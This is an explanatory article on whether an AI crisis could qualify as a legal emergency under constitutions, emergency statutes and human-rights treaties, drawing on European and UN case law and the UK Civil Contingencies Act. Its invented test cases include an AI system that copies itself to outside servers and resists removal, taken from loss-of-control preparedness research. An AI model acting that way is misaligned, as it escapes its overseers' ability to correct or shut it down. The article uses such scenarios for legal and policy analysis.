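# Would an AI crisis count as an emergency under constitutions and human-rights treaties?

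## What is a legal emergency, and which AI crises could be one?

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government may use powers it does not ordinarily have. Depending on the country, ministers may issue decrees in place of laws, restrict movement, take over the functions of regional authorities or temporarily suspend some constitutional rights. Most legal systems provide for this in advance, because a government facing an invasion or an earthquake may be unable to wait for ordinary lawmaking. They also attach conditions, because a government could use the same powers just to escape checks on itself. Drafters wrote most of those conditions with wars, uprisings and natural disasters in mind. A crisis arising from artificial intelligence (AI) might not closely resemble any of these.

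### Crisis and emergency

In everyday speech, an emergency is any grave situation that calls for fast action, but the legal meaning is narrower and more formal. In early December 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a "national emergency" requiring "immediate and bold action" from Congress (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The speech changed no law, and under the US National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September.

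A legal emergency can also exist without a crisis in the ordinary sense. In 2019 President Trump proclaimed a national emergency at the southern border of the United States and used it to divert billions of dollars to build a wall. The proclamation's legal effect did not depend on whether conditions at the border amounted to a crisis in that sense.

The word "crisis" is a poor guide to whether an event is legally an emergency. For a 2025 report on emergencies and human rights, a committee of the International Law Association, a worldwide body of international lawyers, went through United Nations human-rights review documents on 193 states. It found the use of "crisis" in them particularly problematic, because what people call a crisis depends on their country's standard of living and long-term experience. Even a severe event may not be a legal emergency. The International Covenant on Civil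 and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights, has an emergency clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains the clause in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) and writes that "not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies".

Lawyers therefore break the question into parts. The first part is the trigger, the condition that must be met before a government may lawfully use emergency powers. A war can be a trigger, and in some countries a flood can be too. Whether a trigger exists depends on the facts and on how courts and officials read the legal text.

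A declaration is the formal act by which a government or parliament states that an emergency exists. Issuing one does not establish that the legal conditions for an emergency are met, and it can be defective even when the disaster is real. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Sudan's transitional government declared a health emergency without the legislative approval that the country's 2019 Constitutional Declaration required, because no parliament had yet formed. When a state uses exceptional measures without a formal declaration, the situation is called a de facto emergency. The International Law Association gives the example of Russia, which fought the Second Chechen War on its own territory under ordinary defence and counter-terrorism laws.

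In international law, derogation is a state's temporary departure from some of its duties under a human-rights treaty. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state may derogate from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights only if the situation threatens "the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed an emergency. The state must then immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is departing from and why. Some protections, including the right to life and the ban on torture, stay in force regardless.

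Even in normal times, governments can limit many rights without derogating from them, for example by restricting freedom of movement or assembly to some degree. The UN Human Rights Committee considers such limits generally enough during a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident. By the same reasoning, a government dealing with an AI crisis might not need to derogate, even if the danger were grave enough to permit it.

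### Constitutions, statutes and treaties

Emergency rules appear in three layers of law, each with its own triggers. The constitution is the most visible. The International Law Association, using the Comparative Constitutions Project's database of constitutional texts, reports that 166 of 180 constitutions contained an emergency provision in 2021, and that 123 allowed departures from constitutional rights. About 40 therefore provided for emergencies without letting the government suspend rights, and 14 had no emergency provision.

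Governments use these powers often. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. But the figures don't show how broad the clauses are, because a constitution that covers only invasion counts the same as one that covers any serious danger. According to Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the most common conditions for an emergency are war, invasion, rebellion and circumstances that threaten life, the state or its territory. Some constitutions add natural disasters, and only a few expressly mention health emergencies.

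The second layer is ordinary statutes. A parliament can pass a law giving the executive extra powers for a crisis, either before or during it. Finland's Emergency Powers Act of 2011 covers emergencies in general, while Australia's Biosecurity Act of 2015 deals with public health. According to Houlihan and Underwood, the advantage is that the regular constitution keeps operating, so courts can review what ministers do and parliament can change the law. But legislators who write such a law during a crisis may write it badly. Ireland and the United States both relied mainly on ordinary legislation during the pandemic.

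They were not unusual. A 2020 survey of 106 countries, cited by Houlihan and Underwood, found that governments in a slight majority based their pandemic powers on ordinary legislation, although most could have declared a constitutional emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that at least 125 national governments declared a state of emergency over the pandemic. The two findings are compatible because a government can declare an emergency under a statute, and many governments combined ordinary legislation with constitutional emergency powers or moved from one to the other.

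Human-rights treaties form the third layer. A treaty's derogation clause excuses the state from some of its international duties while the danger lasts, but it gives ministers no new domestic powers. The Covenant, the European Convention on Human Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights all contain such clauses, with similar but not identical thresholds. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause.

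Because the layers have separate triggers, a crisis can meet one and not another. Joelle Grogan, writing for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), notes that Ireland's constitution provides for a state of emergency only in time of war or armed rebellion. The pandemic was neither, so the government could not use those constitutional powers and relied on legislation instead. Japan's 1947 constitution has no emergency provision because of past abuse. Liberia's constitution refers to war and civil unrest, much as Ireland's does, but Houlihan and Underwood report that Liberian authorities have read it to include health crises. Whether a crisis qualifies evidently depends on both the wording of the trigger and how broadly officials and judges are willing to read it.

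Many states that declared emergencies at home did not derogate from any treaty. Ten states derogated from the American Convention over COVID-19, and the International Law Association found that only four of them (Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru) also notified the UN under the Covenant. Derogation is optional, so its absence does not show that the pandemic failed the treaty test in a given state. A government may not derogate because ordinary limits on rights are enough for its purposes, or because it has neglected the paperwork. A state that does not notify remains fully bound by the treaty, although human-rights bodies may still consider the emergency when they judge whether a measure was proportionate.

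Of the main derogation clauses, only the Covenant's requires an official proclamation, and the UN Human Rights Committee says the state must follow its own constitution and laws in making it. If no emergency provision in a country's law covers an AI crisis, the country may therefore struggle to derogate lawfully from the Covenant, however dangerous the situation is.

### Three invented AI crises

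There is no settled category of "AI emergency", so it helps to test these rules against specific facts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for government planning. It argues that expert forecasts about AI disagree too much to plan around, but that an invented scenario is enough to work out who would respond and with what authority. In one of its examples, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can then ask which agency would be responsible if this happened today, and what legal powers it would need to stop the system.

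Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It comes in degrees and can exist before anyone is harmed.

A capability jump is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, before it has caused any harm. The concern is what the systems, or the people who use them, might do next.

The first of these definitions is one of several in use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The wording above is close to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The International AI Safety Report of 2026 has a stricter definition, which Gruetzemacher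 adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). It requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition suits a study of catastrophes but is probably too narrow for legal purposes, because it could exclude an uncontrolled but harmless system before anyone had asked whether the law covers it.

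The cases below are invented, and their facts are the same for every legal test. "AI agents" here means AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software much as a person would. Transformers are heavy equipment that changes the voltage of electricity as it moves through the grid.

| Case | What happens | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI agents disable payments and regional power control for nine days in a country of ten million people. Forty people die in disrupted hospitals. | The attack destroys nothing physical. The attacker is unknown. |
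| A2 | The same outage, with the same length and the same number of deaths. | The attack destroys transformers. The attacker is an identified foreign state. |
| B1 | An AI system copies itself to outside servers and resists removal. | It has harmed no one. |
| B2 | An AI system copies itself to outside servers and resists removal. | It disrupts telephone and internet service nationwide. |
| C | A company reports that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks and greatly speeds up AI research. | No harm has occurred. |

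A few cases cannot represent every possible AI crisis, and any selection will be biased. Mengesha and colleagues mention that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios once used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs towards that threat. The cases here vary the facts that most often matter in emergency law: whether harm has already happened, whether it is physical, and whether an enemy is behind it.

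Case A is the most familiar of the three because states have long experience of sabotage and power failures. Its two versions, A1 and A2, differ in both the physical damage and the identity of the attacker. If a legal rule treats them differently, either or both of those facts could be the reason.

In Case B the immediate danger comes from the AI system itself, and no hostile state or rebel group is involved. The law can borrow little from technical practice here. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Existing institutions may also be less ready for Case B than for Case A. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could meet some of the demands of an AI-enabled cyber crisis with their existing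 capabilities, but that loss of control would strain them more. That result is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.

In Case C, a company reports what its own model can do, but there are no victims or damage yet. Capabilities can emerge abruptly, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, so a government might receive such a report with little warning. It would have to decide how far to believe the company, and then whether the danger is close enough to justify acting now, a requirement lawyers call imminence.

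## When does a crisis threaten "the life of the nation"?

Two of the three main derogation clauses contain the phrase "the life of the nation". Judges and monitoring bodies have drawn several conditions from it, including imminence. Most of what lawyers know about the phrase's meaning comes from a handful of European cases, nearly all about political violence.

### The treaty texts

| Treaty | When a state may derogate |
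|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 4 | In a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", if the state has officially proclaimed it |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | In "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation" |
| American Convention on Human Rights, Article 27 | In "war, public danger, or other emergency that threatens the independence or security" of the state |

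The Covenant and the European Convention have similar derogation clauses because the European drafters worked from a UN draft. The main difference is that the Covenant's clause does not mention war, since its drafters did not want a UN treaty to seem to take war for granted. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state in an armed conflict may still derogate from the Covenant, but only if, and only as far as, the conflict threatens the life of the nation.

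The European Court of Human Rights has never had to decide what "war" means in the European Convention on Human Rights. Serious violence or unrest short of war can count as an "other public emergency" anyway, according to the Court's *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025), a case-law summary by its registry that does not bind the judges.

The American text reads more loosely, for two reasons. First, "public danger" is listed separately, and it is unclear whether such a danger must also threaten the state's independence or security. El Salvador proposed the words at the 1969 drafting conference to cover public calamities that might not threaten security. Second, a threat to a state's "security" sounds like a lower bar than a threat to the nation's life. But the American text is stricter than the other two in one respect, because it expressly limits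 a derogation to the time the situation strictly requires.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since narrowed the gap. In a 1987 advisory opinion on habeas corpus, it said that Article 27 applies only in exceptional situations and that a measure permissible in one kind of emergency may be unlawful in another. In 2007 it decided *Zambrano Vélez v. Ecuador*, a case about three men killed by security forces in Guayaquil while an emergency decree against crime was in force. The court drew on the European idea of an exceptional crisis that threatens the organised life of the community, and it faulted the decree for setting no clear limits on the area, duration or rights affected. A government in the Americas would therefore be unwise to rely on the words "public danger" alone.

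The African Charter has no derogation clause, so it sets no such threshold. In a 1995 decision on Chad, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights concluded that even a civil war did not excuse a state from its duties under the Charter. African states can still use the Charter's ordinary limits on rights, and those that have joined the Covenant can derogate from that treaty.

The Covenant's requirement of an official proclamation can also matter in Europe, because Article 15 forbids derogations that conflict with a state's other international obligations. The registry of the European Court, in its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), cites *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), in which the applicants argued that Britain had never officially proclaimed its emergency in Northern Ireland. The Court declined to give an authoritative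 definition of the Covenant's wording, but found that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons was well in keeping with it.

### Lawless and the secret army

The definition that European judges still use comes from their first full ruling on Article 15, in 1961. Ireland suspected G. R. Lawless of taking part in Irish Republican Army (IRA) activities and interned him from July to December 1957 without bringing him before a judge. The European Court of Human Rights found that the ordinary right to liberty did not allow this, so the detention could be lawful only if Ireland had validly derogated.

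In *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)*, the judges defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and poses "a threat to the organised life of the community". They thought the Irish government had reasonably concluded from several facts together that one existed. A secret army was operating in the Republic and using violence for unconstitutional ends. It was also mounting attacks across the border, which endangered relations with the United Kingdom, and its attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. Finally, a deadly ambush had taken place near the border in early July 1957, days before an anniversary that often brought disorder.

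The judges accepted that Ireland faced an emergency even though they acknowledged that ordinary legislation had kept public institutions working more or less normally, so a threat to organised life can evidently exist before that life has broken down.

In the French version of the definition, as given in the European Court of Human Rights' French guide, the danger must be "exceptionnel et imminent", while the English version has only "exceptional". Later bodies have treated imminence as part of the test in both languages.

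### The four conditions of the Greek case

On 21 April 1967 a group of Greek army officers seized power and suspended a series of constitutional rights. Their government told the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, that internal dangers threatened public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought complaints, which led to the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*. The Commission was a separate body that examined complaints before they could reach the Court. In its 1969 report it broke the *Lawless* definition into four conditions:

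- the danger must be actual or imminent;
- its effects must involve the whole nation;
- it must threaten the continuance of the organised life of the community;
- the normal measures that the Convention allows for public safety, health and order must be plainly inadequate.

The new government cited the danger of a Communist takeover, a crisis of constitutional government and a crisis of public order. The Commission was not persuaded that these amounted to an emergency and rejected the derogation.

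The claim about a Communist takeover failed because the threat was not shown to be imminent. The Commission found no evidence that Communists were about to seize the government by force, and a general fear of what a political movement might eventually do was not enough. In *Lawless*, by contrast, the attacks had already begun and were becoming more frequent.

Later cases have relaxed the requirement that the danger affect the whole nation. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the violence was concentrated in Northern Ireland, and in *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the emergency concerned fighting with Kurdish separatists in the south-east. The European Court of Human Rights accepted both emergencies, and its guide now includes the rule that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation. The basis for this rule is slightly weak, though, because nobody in those cases disputed that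 an emergency existed, so the judges never had to decide between opposing arguments.

A derogation for a regional emergency also applies only in the region it covers. Turkey's derogation covered the south-east of the country, so in *Sakık and Others v. Turkey* (1997), Turkey could not use it to justify detaining former members of parliament in Ankara.

The clearest example of a sufficient threat to the organised life of the community is again Northern Ireland. The European Court of Human Rights described the terrorism there as a "particularly far-reaching and acute danger" to the United Kingdom's territory, the province's institutions and the lives of its inhabitants. It has since accepted emergencies after the terrorist attacks in France between 2015 and 2017 and after the attempted military coup in Turkey in 2016. It rejected one that Armenia declared over post-election protests in Yerevan,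 because the government had not shown that the protests, even if large and partly violent, threatened the nation's life. None of these rulings sets a minimum number of deaths or length of disruption.

The French ruling, *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), is the newest of them. It is also the latest judgment in the list of cases selected for updates on the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page, which dates the current guide to August 2026. French authorities had placed the applicants under home curfew because they suspected them of involvement in violence around an international climate summit, not of terrorism. The judges accepted that the terrorist attacks had created an emergency, but whether that emergency could justify these curfews was a separate question.

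The requirement that ordinary measures be plainly inadequate also counted against the Greek government. The Commission saw no sign that the police could not have dealt with the strikes and demonstrations before the coup. In *Lawless*, by contrast, the judges accepted that the ordinary criminal courts could no longer restore order, partly because the IRA was secretive and frightened potential witnesses.

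But that passage of *Lawless* concerned whether internment was strictly necessary, after the judges had already found that an emergency existed. Courts can thus consider the inadequacy of ordinary law twice, first in deciding whether there is an emergency and then in deciding whether to accept a particular measure. European judges tend to apply most of their scrutiny at the second stage. A court may therefore accept that a government faced a real emergency but still rule against it because its normal powers would have been enough.

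### The British detention case

The fullest judicial argument about the threshold concerns an attack that had not yet happened. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the British government concluded that the United Kingdom was a particular target. It believed the threat came mainly, but not only, from foreign nationals in Britain who supported al-Qaeda. It could not deport some of them because they faced a real risk of torture or other ill-treatment in their home countries. It often could not prosecute them either, because of the rules of evidence and the standard of proof in criminal trials.

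The government decided to detain them without charge for as long as the problem lasted. The Convention's right to liberty does not permit this, so in November 2001 the Home Secretary made an order derogating from that right. Parliament passed the necessary statute in two weeks, and the House of Commons had three days to consider its 125 clauses. The authorities eventually detained sixteen men. Each could end his detention by leaving the country, if he could find somewhere to go, and two did, one for Morocco and one for France.

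The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) describes how British courts agreed that there was an emergency but disagreed about whether the detention power was discriminatory. In 2002, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that could examine secret intelligence, found that al-Qaeda had created a public emergency. But it held the derogation unlawful because the detention power discriminated against foreigners. The Court of Appeal agreed about the emergency but reversed the ruling on discrimination. The detainees appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

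#### Lord Hoffmann's dissent

In December 2004, eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords let the finding of an emergency stand, two of them with considerable hesitation. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He did not dispute the evidence that terrorists might mount a serious attack, but he distinguished the life of the nation from the lives of its people. He argued that terrorists could kill many people and destroy property without endangering "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

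Lord Hope gave the fullest answer of those the European Court of Human Rights later quoted. He pointed to al-Qaeda's capacity to cause mass casualties and to have "a devastating effect on the functioning of the nation". The attacks in the United States had shown that capacity, and there was evidence that people in Britain had the will and the means to mount equally destructive attacks.

Lord Hope acknowledged a weak point in the government's case, which was that the Home Secretary had told the Commons in October 2001 that no immediate intelligence pointed to a specific threat to the United Kingdom. He therefore distinguished the emergency that already existed, which consisted of the threat itself, from the emergency of an imminent attack, which had not been reached. He recognised, however, that if an attack came without warning, there might never be a point at which anyone could call it imminent.

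#### The ruling at Strasbourg

Eleven of the detainees took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that the emergency was neither actual nor imminent, that it was not temporary, and that no other Convention state had derogated over al-Qaeda. They pointed out that all the earlier cases concerned terrorist campaigns already under way, and that an "inchoate fear" of attack had never been enough.

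The European Court of Human Rights rejected these arguments in 2009. On imminence, it held that states need not "wait for disaster to strike before taking measures to deal with it". It found that the British authorities could reasonably fear an imminent attack, meaning one that might come without warning at any time. Lord Hope had thought that an attack was not yet imminent but that the threat was itself an emergency, whereas the Strasbourg judges stretched the meaning of "imminent" to cover a danger with no known date.

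The ruling does not mean that every feared danger counts as imminent. The British government had evidence of a hostile organisation with a declared purpose, a recent attack that proved its capability, and supporters inside the country. The judges also noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be very real. They said a court should judge an emergency mainly on the facts known when the state derogated, but may also consider what came to light afterwards.

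The Strasbourg Court also rejected Lord Hoffmann's test, because it had accepted emergencies in the past where state institutions were not in the kind of peril he described. *Lawless* supports the Court's reasoning, since Irish institutions were still working in 1957. Yet his objection has some force. If a credible threat of large terrorist attacks is enough, many states could have claimed an emergency after 2001, but only the United Kingdom did. The judges called this "striking" but left each government to assess the danger to its own people, with some supervision from the Court.

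They also declined to require that an emergency be temporary, because the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. The length of an emergency may still affect whether the response is proportionate.

#### Why the detention was still unlawful

Although the government won the argument about the emergency, it lost the case because Article 15 allows only measures that the situation strictly requires. In 2004 the majority in the House of Lords found that the detention scheme did not rationally address the threat. It covered only foreigners, although British citizens were also part of the threat. Intelligence estimates suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan in the previous five years. The scheme also let suspects leave and carry on their activities abroad, perhaps from as near as France. And the statute was broad enough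 to cover supporters of groups unconnected with the declared emergency.

A milder alternative was also available. The tribunal had released one detainee on bail with an electronic tag, confinement to his home, five telephone calls a day to a security company and no computer or mobile phone. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not prevent terrorist activity. Conditions that worked for a foreign suspect could also work for the others.

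The House of Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Under British law such a declaration does not bind the government, so the remaining detainees were held until March 2005. Parliament then replaced the scheme with control orders that applied to both British and foreign suspects.

Unusually, the government challenged the ruling of its own highest court in the Strasbourg proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the House of Lords that ministers and Parliament had used an immigration measure to address a security problem, which left part of the danger untouched and put an unjustified burden on one group. It found a violation of the right to liberty for nine of the eleven applicants. The judges accepted the shorter detention of the other two, the men who had left for Morocco and France, as a step towards deportation.

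### A stricter threshold at the UN?

The European cases are not authoritative for the Covenant, which has a much wider membership. Two UN texts offer guidance on the Covenant's threshold for an emergency, and both are more cautious than the European cases. In its general comment on emergencies, the UN Human Rights Committee insists that derogations be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and expects states to base them on an objective assessment of the actual situation. A state must also separately justify proclaiming the emergency and each measure it takes.

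The difference has had some practical effect. In 1995 the Committee called the emergency provisions in Northern Ireland excessive and suggested that Britain consider withdrawing its derogation from the Covenant. An applicant relied on these remarks in *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001), but the European Court of Human Rights found nothing in them to show that Britain was in breach of the Covenant.

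The other text is more detailed. A group of international lawyers drew it up in 1984 at a meeting in Siracusa, Italy, and it became the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The principles are not a treaty, but lawyers often use them to interpret the Covenant. They define a threat to the life of the nation in two parts. The danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory. It must also threaten at least one of the following:

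- the physical integrity of the population;
- the state's political independence or territorial integrity;
- the existence or basic functioning of institutions that are indispensable for protecting rights.

This wording resolves two disputes in the European cases. It allows for regional emergencies, but only if the effects reach the whole population, so isolated attacks that kill a number of people would probably not qualify. It also departs from Lord Hoffmann's view, because a threat to the physical integrity of the population is enough even if the institutions of government are safe.

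The Siracusa Principles are stricter about future dangers than the 2009 judgment, at least in tone. They require an "actual or imminent danger" and rule out measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". One can reconcile the two by arguing that Britain had more than an apprehension in 2001, given what al-Qaeda had just done. But a state that could show only that a grave harm was possible, with no sign that it might happen soon, would not meet the Siracusa standard. It might well lose at Strasbourg too, although the Court has not had to decide such a case.

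The UN Economic and Social Council text also puts the burden of justification on the state and requires it to proclaim an emergency in good faith. Internal conflict or unrest does not qualify unless it poses a grave and imminent threat to the life of the nation. Like the Human Rights Committee, the text treats derogation as unnecessary where the Covenant's ordinary limits on rights would be adequate.

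Every emergency listed as accepted in the European Court of Human Rights' 2025 guide arose from terrorism, separatist violence or an attempted coup. The guide also discusses a pandemic case, *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), in which the state had derogated to impose a general lockdown. The judges did not examine the derogation because the applicant had relied only on the right to liberty, which they found did not apply. How the conditions apply to a danger without a human enemy is therefore less certain than their settled wording suggests. The treaty texts do not limit these conditions to hostile acts, and the Human Rights Committee discusses natural catastrophes and industrial accidents under the same test.

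### A checklist for the treaty threshold

These questions combine the European conditions with the UN texts. A crisis that satisfied them would count as an emergency, but that would not make any particular response lawful.

1. Has the harm begun, or does the evidence available now show that it could begin at any time?
2. Does the danger affect the population as a whole, even if the events are confined to one region?
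3. Does it threaten the physical safety of the population, the state's territory or independence, or the basic functioning of its institutions?
4. Would ordinary powers, including the limits on rights that treaties allow in normal times, plainly be inadequate?
5. Can the government support its answers with objective evidence and, if it wants to derogate from the Covenant, has it officially proclaimed the emergency?

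## How do national laws define an emergency?

Emergency powers come from national law, so a government may lack them even when a crisis meets the treaty threshold. The International Law Association found that constitutions very rarely refer to human-rights treaties, although a few, including those of Cyprus, Namibia and South Africa, use similar wording.

Whether a law covers a new kind of crisis depends largely on its trigger, the condition that must be met before an emergency can be declared. A cause-based trigger specifies a kind of event, such as an invasion or an earthquake, while an effect-based trigger specifies a harm or danger, whatever its cause. Many laws combine the two, and a few constitutions hardly define an emergency at all.

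| Drafting | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-based | North Macedonia, Article 125 | It is fairly easy to check whether the event has happened | A grave crisis of an unlisted kind does not count |
| Effect-based | Slovenia, Article 92 | It can cover events nobody foresaw | Much depends on how officials judge the danger |
| Mixed | South Africa, section 37; UK Civil Contingencies Act | It gives some guidance and leaves some room | The list may grow until it excludes little |
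| Undefined | Egypt, Article 154 | No crisis falls outside it | The constitution gives courts almost nothing to apply |

### Lists of causes

North Macedonia's constitution lists unusually few grounds for an emergency. Under Article 125, a state of emergency exists when "major natural disasters or epidemics" occur, according to *Cyberattacks as Grounds for the Declaration of a State of Emergency* (Dacar, 2025). A separate article covers war. A crisis that fits neither article gives the government no constitutional emergency powers, even if it harms many people.

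The law professor Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, who later became the country's president, defended this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Republika's *It is good that the constitution specifies what state of emergency is*, she says that broader constitutions can allow an emergency over riots, terrorist attacks or large strikes. She thought her country was better off without a broader clause, because with one it would have declared a state of emergency before the pandemic.

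Most constitutions have longer lists. Dacar finds three groups of causes that recur across legal systems: external attacks, internal unrest, and natural or industrial disasters. Most European countries have a separate regime for each kind of threat. Germany's Basic Law, for instance, has different articles for armed attack, a breakdown of the constitutional order, and natural disasters. A German government facing an unfamiliar crisis would therefore have to decide which article, if any, covered it. Spain's mildest regime, the state of alarm, is more flexible because it also covers serious disruptions to public services.

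### Dangers of any origin

Slovenia and North Macedonia both left Yugoslavia and adopted constitutions in 1991, but they took opposite approaches to defining an emergency. Article 92 of Legislationline's *Constitution of the Republic of Slovenia* (1991) provides for a state of emergency whenever "a great and general danger threatens the existence of the state". The clause names no events, so a software failure could in principle qualify as easily as a flood.

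A clause that defines an emergency by its effects covers every kind of cause, but it can still be very hard to satisfy. If it requires a threat to the state's existence, very few floods or software failures would qualify in practice, because a disaster could kill thousands of people without endangering the state. Read literally, this requirement is stricter than the test the European Court of Human Rights applies and close to the one Lord Hoffmann proposed in the British detention case.

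Section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996) requires a threat to "the life of the nation" before anyone can declare a state of emergency. The threat may come from war, invasion, a general uprising, disorder, a natural disaster or some "other public emergency". The last phrase allows for other causes, though courts in common-law countries sometimes limit such phrases to things of the same kind as the listed items. That limit would probably not exclude a technological crisis, because war and natural disaster have little in common except their gravity.

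The country's interim constitution, in force before 1997, had no such open-ended category. According to Polity's *State of Emergency Act, 1995* (1995), it allowed an emergency only when "war, invasion, general insurrection or disorder" threatened the security of the Republic, or "at a time of national disaster". The final text thus covers more kinds of event but requires a graver danger, since a threat to the nation's life is more serious than a threat to its security.

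Section 37 also requires that the declaration be "necessary to restore peace and order". The word "restore" suggests that peace and order have already broken down. A deadly failure that caused no public disorder might therefore not qualify, and neither might a danger that had not yet caused harm.

### Constitutions that hardly define the term

Article 154 of Egypt's constitution provides that the president declares an emergency, after consulting the cabinet, "in the manner regulated by law". The International Law Association cites the article as an example of a clause that does not define "emergency". An ordinary statute may supply a definition, but a parliament can usually change a statute more easily than a constitution.

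Other clauses do name a danger, but so loosely that they exclude little. The same report cites Article 96 of Chad's constitution, which refers to a threat to the "Institutions of the Republic" or the "fulfilment of international commitments". It also cites Myanmar's Article 412, which covers a situation that "endangers the lives, shelter or property of the public". Both clauses are effect-based, but the quoted words from Myanmar's constitution set no minimum scale, so a fire in one apartment building could fit them.

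### A worked example from Britain

The United Kingdom has no single written constitution, and its general emergency powers are in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Ministers can use it to make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Section 19 defines an emergency as one of the following:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, or in one of its parts or regions;
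- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there;
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

A threat to human welfare counts only if the event involves, causes or may cause at least one of eight harms. Four are loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, and damage to property. The other four are disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel; of communications; of transport; and of health services.

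For welfare and the environment, the law therefore defines an emergency by its effects, using a closed list of harms. Any kind of event that threatens one of those harms can qualify, even if it happens abroad, so a failure at a foreign data centre could be an emergency in Britain. For security, the law instead names the causes. An earlier version of the bill covered any event that threatened national security, but the government narrowed it to war and terrorism in October 2004. An AI system that endangered national security without war or terrorism would qualify only if it also threatened one of the listed harms to people or the environment.

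A listed harm counts as an emergency only if it threatens serious damage. Baroness Scotland, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, gave the example of a single case of illness, which is on the list but does not threaten serious damage to the welfare of a whole region.

#### The missing word "electronic"

The Act refers to "disruption of a system of communication" and does not mention electronic systems, though the original bill did. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004) records a House of Commons committee's debate about this in February 2004. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, asked why an internet virus should be a trigger if it did not also disrupt food, money, health or anything else on the list. Fiona Mactaggart, a Home Office minister, suggested that a communications failure might affect air traffic control. Heald replied that this would count as disruption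 of transport anyway. His amendment to delete communications from the list failed by ten votes to seven.

Mactaggart also told the committee that the Sobig virus, a computer worm that had spread by email the year before, would not have met the test, because it had not seriously threatened human welfare.

Parliament removed the word "electronic" later that year without meaning to exclude computer networks. Hansard's *HL Deb 19 October 2004 vol 665 cc716-64* (2004) records that Baroness Scotland proposed the change because "any system of communication" already covered both electronic and other systems. An attack on the internet or the telephone network can therefore satisfy this part of the definition without damaging any equipment.

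Several peers asked what ministers could do about such a failure that the network companies would not already be doing. Baroness Scotland answered that the powers were mainly for dealing with the consequences, not repairing the network, and that the government might have to order people to do things they considered uneconomic. Lord Elton, who was critical of the bill, offered a better example. If electronic systems failed, people who relied on state benefits would soon run out of money, and someone would need legal authority to issue payments or vouchers.

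#### Necessity and urgency

Even a genuine emergency does not by itself give ministers these powers. Section 21, which *Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Section 21* shows unchanged as of July 2026, sets three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for that provision is urgent.

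The necessity condition tests whether existing legislation would be enough. Ministers can meet it by showing that relying on existing law would risk serious delay, that checking whether they could rely on it would risk such a delay, or that the law "might be insufficiently effective". The word "might" makes the condition fairly easy to satisfy, but it still excludes some real dangers. Baroness Scotland accepted that threats to the environment could justify emergency powers, but not that the current loss of biodiversity did, because emergency powers were not a necessary or proportionate way to deal with it.

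Ministers described the safeguards as a "triple lock", counting necessity and urgency as one and adding proportionality. In the Act, proportionality limits what the regulations may contain, but it is not one of the conditions in section 21.

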